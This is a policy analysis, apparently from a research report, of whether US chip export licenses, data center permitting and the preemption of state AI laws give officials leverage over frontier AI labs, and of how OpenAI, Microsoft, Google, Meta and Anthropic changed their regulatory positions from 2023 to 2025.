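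Before these approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun had also bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The order of events doesn't show that the stake led to the licenses. If it did help, it competes with the implicit bargain as an explanation, since an official whose family profits from a foreign buyer has a reason to approve the sale whatever OpenAI says about regulation. The investment pledges are a more open case of the same problem. The administration's counterpart in the Gulf could offer money and, later, military support, and a lab's silence was worth little compared with those.

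### What the July 2026 rule changed

Commerce's new rule took effect on July 10, 2026, and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. It moved the UAE out of groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and into A:5, alongside close American allies. Just Security described the result as near-unfettered access to American AI technology for the UAE's government and G42. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), cautioned against press reports of license-free trade, and the text of the rule supports the caution. AI chips bound for the UAE still need a license unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a list of approved recipients. In July the list contained:

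- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and a related company, Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries and no end date

G42 and Core42 are supposed to become American companies before their approval runs out. If they don't, they have to apply again.

BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year and valued the saved paperwork at $950. The figure is small because it covers only the hours spent on forms, not the delay and risk of refusal that matter to a company waiting on a billion-dollar shipment.

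Officials kept considerable discretion over who joins the list. When a company applies, the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The criteria are national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that the rule doesn't specify what an applicant should submit. BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm that isn't on the list. MGX had used a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar) from the Trump family's crypto venture for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

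Anthropic isn't on the July list, and Commerce gave no reason in the rule. The omission is only weak evidence of a grudge. Commerce had lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models only ten days before the rule took effect, and the company had publicly supported the Diffusion Rule. But Anthropic wasn't a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, and it rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all on the list, so leaving it off did it little harm. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic applied and Commerce refused while accepting similar companies.

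xAI is a useful comparison. Elon Musk reportedly opposed the 2025 deal because he thought it favored OpenAI, yet fourteen months later his company was on the list. Opposing an administration's deal evidently doesn't always cost a company the benefits. Musk's reported complaint, though, was that his own company was missing out, which officials can settle by including it. They can't satisfy a critic who thinks the chips shouldn't go at all in the same way.

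The rule did not ease licensing for Saudi Arabia, which remains in Country Group D:4, so Humain and anyone building with it still need licenses. Just Security predicted that Saudi Arabia and Israel would ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

### War damage and the November 2026 rule

The war that began in February 2026 made some of this access less valuable. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location, near an air base that hosts American troops. By September, Reuters' sources expected the 5-gigawatt campus to become a network of sites across the country, with air defenses and some facilities underground. They expected the first phase to go ahead at its existing site with extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were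 due before the end of 2026. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Humain also kept to its plan for more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data center projects press ahead despite the risks of war* (2026).

The economics had worsened, though. In a Just Security analysis, a UAE data center earns less than an American one, assuming a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. For a lab choosing where to build, permission to build in Abu Dhabi was worth less in July 2026 than it would have been a year earlier. In the earlier model, b had fallen before officials made the favor more secure.

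In November Commerce tightened the rules again. It restored the formal license requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the five countries already mentioned. It also began to require a license for chips going anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Data centers that already served such customers had 90 days to get a license.

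The November control still applies to the companies on the UAE list, because the July approvals don't override controls based on how a buyer uses the chips. OpenAI or Oracle can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a license unless the data center will rent substantial capacity to a Chinese company. A lab can avoid the new requirement by turning such customers away, so the requirement gives officials less leverage than a license on every shipment did.

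BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also described the agency's own rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A company that had spent a year cultivating Lutnick therefore had reason to wonder how much his goodwill could still help.

### How exposed each lab is

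No lab publishes the Gulf's share of its computing capacity, so the comparison has to rest on announced projects.

| Lab | Computing in the Gulf | License position | Gulf capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate UAE: 200 megawatts due in 2026, 1 gigawatt planned | Exempt in the UAE, but G42's exemption expires in April 2027 | Investors include MGX; Gulf funds reportedly discussing a new round |
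| xAI | 500 megawatts planned with Humain in Saudi Arabia | Exempt in the UAE; the Saudi project needs licenses | Investors include Qatari and Emirati funds |
| Anthropic | Indirect, through Microsoft's chips in the UAE | Not exempt itself; Microsoft is | Sought since 2025 |
| Google and Meta | Not partners in Stargate UAE | Exempt in the UAE | Mostly pay from their own revenue and borrowing |

In 2025 OpenAI and its partners committed to build 10 gigawatts of computing capacity for Stargate in the United States. The Abu Dhabi site's full gigawatt is a tenth of that, and its first 200 megawatts are 2%. OpenAI has signed other large computing deals, so the site's share of its total capacity is probably lower. Some of the site's capacity would also serve Emirati agencies and businesses. Losing the site would set OpenAI back and embarrass it, but would hardly threaten the company.

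xAI may be more exposed in proportion. At the rate of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, its 500-megawatt Saudi project would hold about 175,000. In mid-2025 its main site in Tennessee, then the largest AI cluster in the world, had 200,000 older ones. xAI has grown since, which lowers the share. Unlike OpenAI's project, the Saudi one still depends on a license for each sale.

Gulf capital also ties labs to the region, possibly more strongly than data centers do. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A lab can build a data center in another country more easily than it can replace an investor of that size.

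Anthropic had been warier of Gulf money and had ruled out Saudi investors in 2024. In July 2025, Wired published a leaked memo in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment because staying at the frontier without it would be hard. Amodei reportedly accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, and worried that the prospect of further investment would give such investors some soft power over the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in an Anthropic funding round that September. Anthropic changed its position because it needed money, with no sign of pressure from Washington, so commercial need can explain a lab's change of position without an implicit bargain. Amodei's worry about investors closely resembles the bargain claim, but concerns foreign governments rather than the American one.

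Washington has some influence over Gulf investment in AI labs because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review foreign stakes in American companies. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by the lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), notes that companies on the July list will have fewer mandatory filings with the committee when they invest in American businesses. MGX, which has been among the most active Gulf investors in AI labs, wasn't on the list.

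### Whether officials lost leverage

Before July 2026, officials could hold up a lab's project in the UAE by leaving its application pending at Commerce. Several applications sat there for months in 2025, and outsiders couldn't tell a security review from a punishment. To stop chips for OpenAI now, Commerce would have to take the company off a published list or change the rule. It could do either quickly, but the action would be public and dated. OpenAI could challenge it in court, and reporters would ask whether something OpenAI had said the week before had prompted it. This makes quiet retaliation, which an implicit bargain depends on, harder.

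OpenAI's freedom is limited, however, because the exemption requires both the consignee and every end user to be on the list. If G42 receives or uses the chips at Stargate UAE, the project needs G42 to be approved as well as OpenAI, and G42's approval expires in April 2027. Officials will have some say in whether G42 counts as an American company by then.

If the bargain claim is right, OpenAI should have become somewhat more outspoken after its exemption in July 2026, and xAI, which was still waiting for its Saudi licenses, should have changed less. OpenAI's statements about the Gulf show little sign of such a change. It thanked Trump for his support when it announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, and in September 2026 it told Reuters that it was making "good progress" there. Any company would say such things about a project it wants to finish, so they don't show whether OpenAI was holding anything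 back. Musk reportedly objected to the original deal when xAI had no share in it, so commercial interest is enough to explain his objection.

The test is also weaker than it looks because Commerce chose which companies to exempt and may have chosen ones it already trusted. The exemption came five weeks after Trump's order on access to new models, so a small part of OpenAI's computing became more secure just as the company came to need officials' goodwill to release its products. If OpenAI stayed cautious in what it said after July, that could be because the Gulf licenses had never influenced it, or because its product releases were now at risk and mattered more.

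## Energy permits and protection from state AI laws

Inside the United States, the labs and their partners need land, electricity and permits, and they have to follow state AI laws. The administration has offered to help with all of these, but it has much less control over them than over chip exports. Most of its help also goes to every large developer at once, so officials can't easily withhold it from a critic.

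### Who decides whether a data center gets power

For most sites, a developer deals mainly with state and local authorities and with the local utility. Federal officials come in at particular steps.

| Step | Federal part | State, local or utility part |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Leases on federal land and military bases | Zoning and building permits elsewhere |
| Environmental review | Applies when a project needs a federal permit, federal land or substantial federal money | Some states have review laws of their own |
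| Air permits for gas turbines and backup generators | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national rules | State and local agencies issue most permits |
| Building in streams or wetlands | The Army Corps of Engineers issues permits | States certify water quality |
| Grid connection | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rules of regional grid operators | Utilities build the connection, and states regulate what customers pay |

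A data center project on private land that buys its power from a utility may need few federal approvals. A state can also stop it, even if the federal government supports it. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to construction of new data centers over 50 megawatts, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

### The permitting order and the federal sites

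On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permitting for data centers. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers help to "qualifying projects". A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, or if it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can also designate projects that meet none of these tests.

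Frontier labs rarely need that power to designate, even though it appears to leave room for favoritism. The order defines a data center project as one that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so every such project qualifies on size alone. The labs' big sites easily exceed this threshold. Stargate, for example, plans 10 gigawatts of capacity, and a single gigawatt is ten times the minimum. Designation matters mainly for smaller power lines, turbine plants and chip factories.

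Much of the promised relief is equally general. Trump told agencies to create more categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of construction from detailed environmental review. He also told the EPA to ease its air and water rules, and the Army to consider a single nationwide permit for data center work in wetlands. These changes would help Anthropic's landlords as much as OpenAI's. But the law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many of them require new regulations, which take a long time and are likely to bring lawsuits.

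Officials have more choice over land and money. Commerce was to start a financial support program that could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies must presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost gives the government no substantial control over it, so the aid alone would not trigger an environmental review. Interior and Energy are to offer sites on federal land after consulting Commerce about which sponsors should get them, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. The Pentagon, however, must lease its land competitively. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, a company denied a site can't use the order to challenge the decision in court.

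In July 2025, the Energy Department chose the first four of its sites to offer for AI projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A site could be a real favor to a named company, but that company would be the project's sponsor, its lead financial backer, which may be a developer or a cloud company that rents to several labs. President Biden had already ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI in January 2025, in an order that Trump later replaced with his own, so the offer is weak evidence that officials were rewarding labs for anything they had said since.

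### Connecting to the grid

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. States and utilities had mostly handled this for large customers. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to take charge of connecting customers with loads above 20 megawatts to the high-voltage network. The president appoints FERC's five members, and the Senate confirms them.

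On June 18, 2026, FERC did less than the administration wanted but put the regional grid operators on a "short leash", according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. It issued show-cause orders requiring the operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if they failed to act, adding, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty", as quoted by Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*. His statement comes close to what Wu meant by an agency threat, though LaCerte was addressing grid operators, not labs.

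In October, FERC rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM Interconnection curtail power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. The commission found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

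Five grid operators filed proposals for broader reforms in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Others focused on customers that can reduce their electricity use, rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These were still proposals in early December.

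Officials can do little bargaining with rules of this kind because a grid operator's tariff (its published terms of service) covers every customer in its region, and federal law forbids undue discrimination among them. But the electrical engineer Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expected customers who can cut their use when the grid is strained to get power faster. A lab that can pause a training run or pay for its own power plant has an advantage whether or not its chief executive supports the president.

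### From a failed moratorium to an executive order

The labs also want relief from state AI laws. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024, according to a tracking firm's count cited by S&P Global.

Republicans first tried to stop these laws through Congress. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's version tied the ban to federal broadband money (Fierce Network, *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations*). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, members of both parties had objected, as had Republican governors, who were worried about child safety and states' rights. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers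 try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but it did not become law.

Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and set several agencies to work against state laws in the meantime:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
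- Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any that make AI models alter truthful outputs, or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- Commerce also had to make states on the list ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.

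Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill, but told them to leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety and most on data center infrastructure. Even if Congress passed exactly what the order describes, New York could probably keep its halt on construction.

The grant conditions are an explicit version of the trade that labs and officials supposedly make tacitly. A state with an existing law that conflicts with the conditions could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the funding.

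### Why the president cannot do it alone

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes, treaties, and agency regulations authorized by Congress override conflicting state law. An executive order is an instruction to the president's subordinates. The president can use one to direct government lawyers to sue Colorado, but Colorado's law stays in force until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it, or the state changes it.

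OpenAI had pointed this out nine months earlier. In March 2025 it answered a White House request for ideas by asking for preemption, and a footnote on page 6 of its submission reads, "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress." National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that opponents of the order would quote the footnote in court as an admission by one of the main beneficiaries. That prediction probably overstates the footnote's legal weight, because judges decide for themselves what the Constitution requires and a company's policy paper doesn't bind them. The footnote is better evidence that OpenAI knew the White House could not deliver preemption on its own and was asking for the administration's support in getting it from Congress.

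In the same submission, OpenAI offered to share data voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from the 781 AI bills then pending in the states, according to a lawyer's commentary, *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). So at least one lab was willing to offer the government something for preemption. But it offered cooperation, in a public document, which is very different from keeping quiet about safety.

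The order's threat to cut off broadband money also has legal limits. Commerce may do so only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and the telecom analyst Blair Levin told Fierce Network that the condition was "almost certainly illegal" because nothing in the statute authorizes it. The sums are still large. About $21 billion of the $42.45 billion program is going toward building networks, which leaves roughly as much for other uses. News From The States reported that New Mexico was still waiting for $293 million, or 43% of its share, which it wanted for workforce training, schools and libraries.

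### What the order produced

The president's threat did little to deter states from regulating AI. Legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to an Associated Press story, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). As of June, the White House had given no sign that it would withhold money or sue a state itself. Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen dismissed the threat, and her bill on frontier models passed almost unanimously. State legislators answer to voters who mostly like AI regulation, so they risk less by defying the president than a company with shareholders does.

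The Justice Department joined a lawsuit that a lab had started. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which covered AI used for decisions such as lending and hiring. It was the only state AI law that Trump's order had singled out (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). About two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was intervening, objecting that the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to the law firm Proskauer, this was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

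xAI gained something quickly. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against the company until the court had ruled on its request for an injunction, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported. On May 14, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. From January 2027 companies will have to tell people when an automated system is used to decide something like a loan or a job, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

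The administration's intervention in xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law is the closest its preemption effort came to a favor for one lab, but it need not have been a reward. The administration had attacked the law four months before xAI sued, and its objections had more to do with diversity policy than with frontier AI. Political agreement is enough to explain the intervention. It is also unclear how much the lawsuit influenced Colorado, which had already delayed the law once after heavy criticism from industry.

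In February 2026, the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to a fairly mild AI transparency bill from a Republican legislator in Utah. AI companies didn't seem particularly worried about the bill, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. If the labs had captured federal policy on state laws, officials would have had little reason to fight this bill. The White House evidently had its own objections to state regulation, and the labs did not need to stay silent in exchange for its opposition.

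The FTC's effort to protect companies from state AI laws could also create legal risk for them. On July 1 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. It warned that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with such laws may be deceiving consumers and could face federal enforcement, Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported. A company could then face action from Colorado for ignoring the state's law or from the FTC for following it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. If the statement takes effect anyway, officials will be able to choose which companies to pursue, which will give them some leverage over the labs they are protecting.

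None of this protects a lab from ordinary state consumer law. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the states relied on their laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Preemption bills usually leave such general laws in place.

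### Frontier AI law in December 2026

Three states have laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027 and requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits of these companies.

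Congress has passed nothing comparable. In March 2026 the White House sent it a legislative framework that again asked for a minimally burdensome national standard. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leading members of both parties criticized the draft. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

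Obernolte and Trahan's bill became the FRONTIER Act. The original version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so even this fairly narrow preemption would have been valuable to the labs. Trahan's November 19 revision instead proposes "floor preemption", which lets states be stricter than the federal government but not more lenient.

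In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress arrived, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By early December, momentum had reversed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

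The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities. A lab that spent 2025 hoping the federal government would protect it from state laws could now face strict rules from both.

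### What preemption is worth as a favor

Preemption is a poor thing to bargain with, because the executive can promise only to try to secure it. Suppose a national standard would save a lab $400 million, and the White House's full support raises its chance of passing from 10% to 20%. That support is worth $40 million to the lab. The hypothetical favor in the earlier model, which officials could deliver every quarter on their own authority, had a future value of $950 million. The real chances of passage are hard to know, but a 99 to 1 vote gives little reason to think they were high, and they fell further when Democrats won the House in November 2026.

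Officials would also struggle to withhold preemption from a lab that annoyed them, because a statute that overrides California's law would protect Anthropic along with every other lab. Whether one lab stayed quiet or criticized officials would hardly affect its protection, so each lab would do better to leave staying quiet to the others. Officials can treat labs differently only in narrower decisions, such as which company's lawsuit to join or which company the FTC investigates.

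The administration also needed no inducement. It opposed state AI laws on principle and was willing to fight Utah Republicans over a bill that the industry hardly cared about. In the earlier model's terms, officials lost nothing by granting the favor, or even gained from it.

Most labs would have wanted a single national standard under any president, since following one set of rules is cheaper than following fifty. A lab's request for preemption therefore isn't evidence that it has softened its position to please this administration. Its position on what should replace the state laws is more informative. A lab that once asked for federal safety requirements along with preemption, and later asked for preemption alone, would have made a concession.

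## What the labs told governments about regulation, 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI came closest of the frontier labs to making such a concession. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal agency that would license powerful AI models. By March 2025 the company was asking the White House for relief from state laws and offering a voluntary partnership in return. But OpenAI had started to resist specific safety rules well before Trump returned to office in January 2025, so fear of his administration can explain only part of the change.

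### OpenAI's request for a licensing agency

At the hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would adopt if they were in charge. Altman's answer is in the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*:

- A federal agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke a license.
- Safety standards, including specific tests that a model has to pass before release. One example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet.
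- Independent audits by outside experts.

Sam Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) called regulation "essential", and Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that he was struck to hear companies "plead with us to regulate them". Four weeks later OpenAI repeated the request to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported "registration and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and noted that governments already license air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

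When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a license would be for, Altman said that current models didn't need one, so GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have been exempt. He wanted licensing as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he has described as AI that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields. A rule like that would place little burden on a leading lab in the short run, and it might later keep out competitors.

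### OpenAI's position in 2025

OpenAI made its March 2025 request for preemption in its submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed that labs work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Labs that took part would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. The plan would have let labs choose whether the government tested their models, whereas Altman's 2023 plan would have required them to get the government's permission before releasing a powerful one.

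OpenAI no longer called for mandatory safety rules, but it still wanted federal technical standards for national security risks. It also suggested "reimagining" the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the center that now tests models, as the labs' main point of contact.

When Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would be. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The question was leading, since few witnesses would defend anything heavy-handed, but the agency Altman had proposed two years earlier would have approved models before release. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said,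 "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

When Senator Brian Schatz asked him whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, and that "some policy is good". He added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he "learned more about how the world works".

Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), contained no request for regulation. In it he promoted Stargate and OpenAI for Countries, a program OpenAI had announced the day before (Fortune, 2025). Under the program, foreign governments would get help building data centers and invest in Stargate in exchange. He also predicted that AGI would arrive "during President Trump's time in office". In 2023 he had argued for licensing because AGI was approaching, so by his own reasoning the case for licensing had become stronger. He may have changed his mind about governments while still believing in the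 danger, which is roughly what he told Schatz.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, while the state was considering SB 53, which became its frontier AI law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, quotes the company as warning that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". OpenAI urged California to align with federal and international guidelines. Congress had passed no safety requirements for frontier models, so aligning with the federal government would have left those models with no binding safety requirements in the US.

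Part of the contrast between 2023 and 2025 comes from who was asking. NTIA asked about accountability, whereas the White House asked how to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, soon promoted his own licensing plan. Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, said that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. Neither committee issues export licenses, and a witness who adapts to the committee isn't necessarily trying to please the president.

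### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, reversed itself just as clearly. In May 2023 its president published a plan for regulation, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), it called for a new agency and for licenses covering both the most capable models and the data centers that train and run them. That September, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), Smith endorsed the licensing plan of Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley before their subcommittee. He also wanted a law requiring "safety brakes" on AI that controls systems such as the power grid, and told senators that similar brakes had made elevators safe. He favored replacing Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI.

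At a hearing in May 2025, Smith agreed with Altman and said Congress had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states. He also complained that a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine. Opposing licensing while asking for faster federal permits fits the bargain claim, but Smith made both points openly, and any company that builds data centers would want faster permits. His earlier support for licensing wasn't obviously selfless either, because a company of Microsoft's size could get its data centers licensed more easily than a small cloud company could.

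Google had less to retreat from. In its submission for the Action Plan, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and credited the new administration with starting to correct this. It asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It wanted evaluations to stay voluntary and opposed broad disclosure requirements, preferring the technical reports that labs already publish. It also wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

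Some of Google's requests were less obviously welcome to an administration that disliked talk of safety. The company asked officials to keep existing limits on national security agencies' use of AI and to maintain the government's ability to evaluate frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons. A separate Google paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, suggested that federal policymakers consider a "frontier AI regulatory organization".

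Under both Biden and Trump, Meta's main request was that the government leave it free to release models whose weights anyone can download. In a submission to NTIA under Biden, Meta (2024) called open source "the foundation of U.S. innovation and global technological leadership". A year later it told the Trump administration that open models were essential to "ensure American AI dominance", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta now used the administration's word, "dominance", but its reasoning had changed less than its wording, since it had already appealed to national security in 2024.

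Platformer also counted uses of the word "safety" in the companies' 2025 submissions and found one each by OpenAI and Google and none by Meta. It concluded that the companies had absorbed Vice President JD Vance's warning, a month earlier, against "hand-wringing about safety". OpenAI actually used the word at least three times, but mostly in the names of institutions or in passages about foreign standards, so Platformer's general impression is more reliable than its count.

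### What Anthropic kept asking for

Meyer (2025) wrote in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies "don't all want the same things". Anthropic differed the most on testing. In March 2025 it asked the White House to oversee tests of models for national security risks and to tighten chip export controls, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025).

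Anthropic also adapted its language to its audience. Anthropic (2025) opened the submission by supporting "America's dominance and leadership in artificial intelligence". The word "safety" appeared only in the name of the AI Safety Institute, according to Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. He compared the approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. Anthropic reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the intent was clearly malicious, and argued that the government therefore needed to be able to test new models quickly. This was mild self-censorship at most, because officials still received the request and the reason for it.

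Anthropic also opposed the administration's allies on a pending bill in 2025, lobbying against its ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei argued publicly that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. After the White House published the Action Plan, Anthropic praised the plan's support for infrastructure and testing but called transparency standards and strict export controls "crucial next steps". In September it endorsed SB 53 as a "trust-but-verify" approach.

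In that endorsement, Anthropic said it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state rules. The Future of Life Institute treats this as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state regulation. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can want Congress to act and still defend state laws until it does.

Even so, Anthropic wanted less in 2025 than OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted in 2023. It asked for transparency rules and for a government that could run tests, but not for an agency that could refuse a license. It had also been cautious before Trump's return. In 2024 it objected to parts of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, and helped soften them before Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it was already publishing a safety framework of the kind the bill requires, so the bill would require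 little new from it and might bind competitors who did less.

### The positions side by side

The table covers each company's own statements, plus lobbying in Europe where the record is clear. A dash means the company took no clear position in these statements.

| Lab and year | Licensing | Mandatory testing | Transparency rules | Liability | Preemption of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | For, but only for future models | For, before release | For publishing test results; sought delay in the EU | Wanted a new framework; sought limits in the EU | – |
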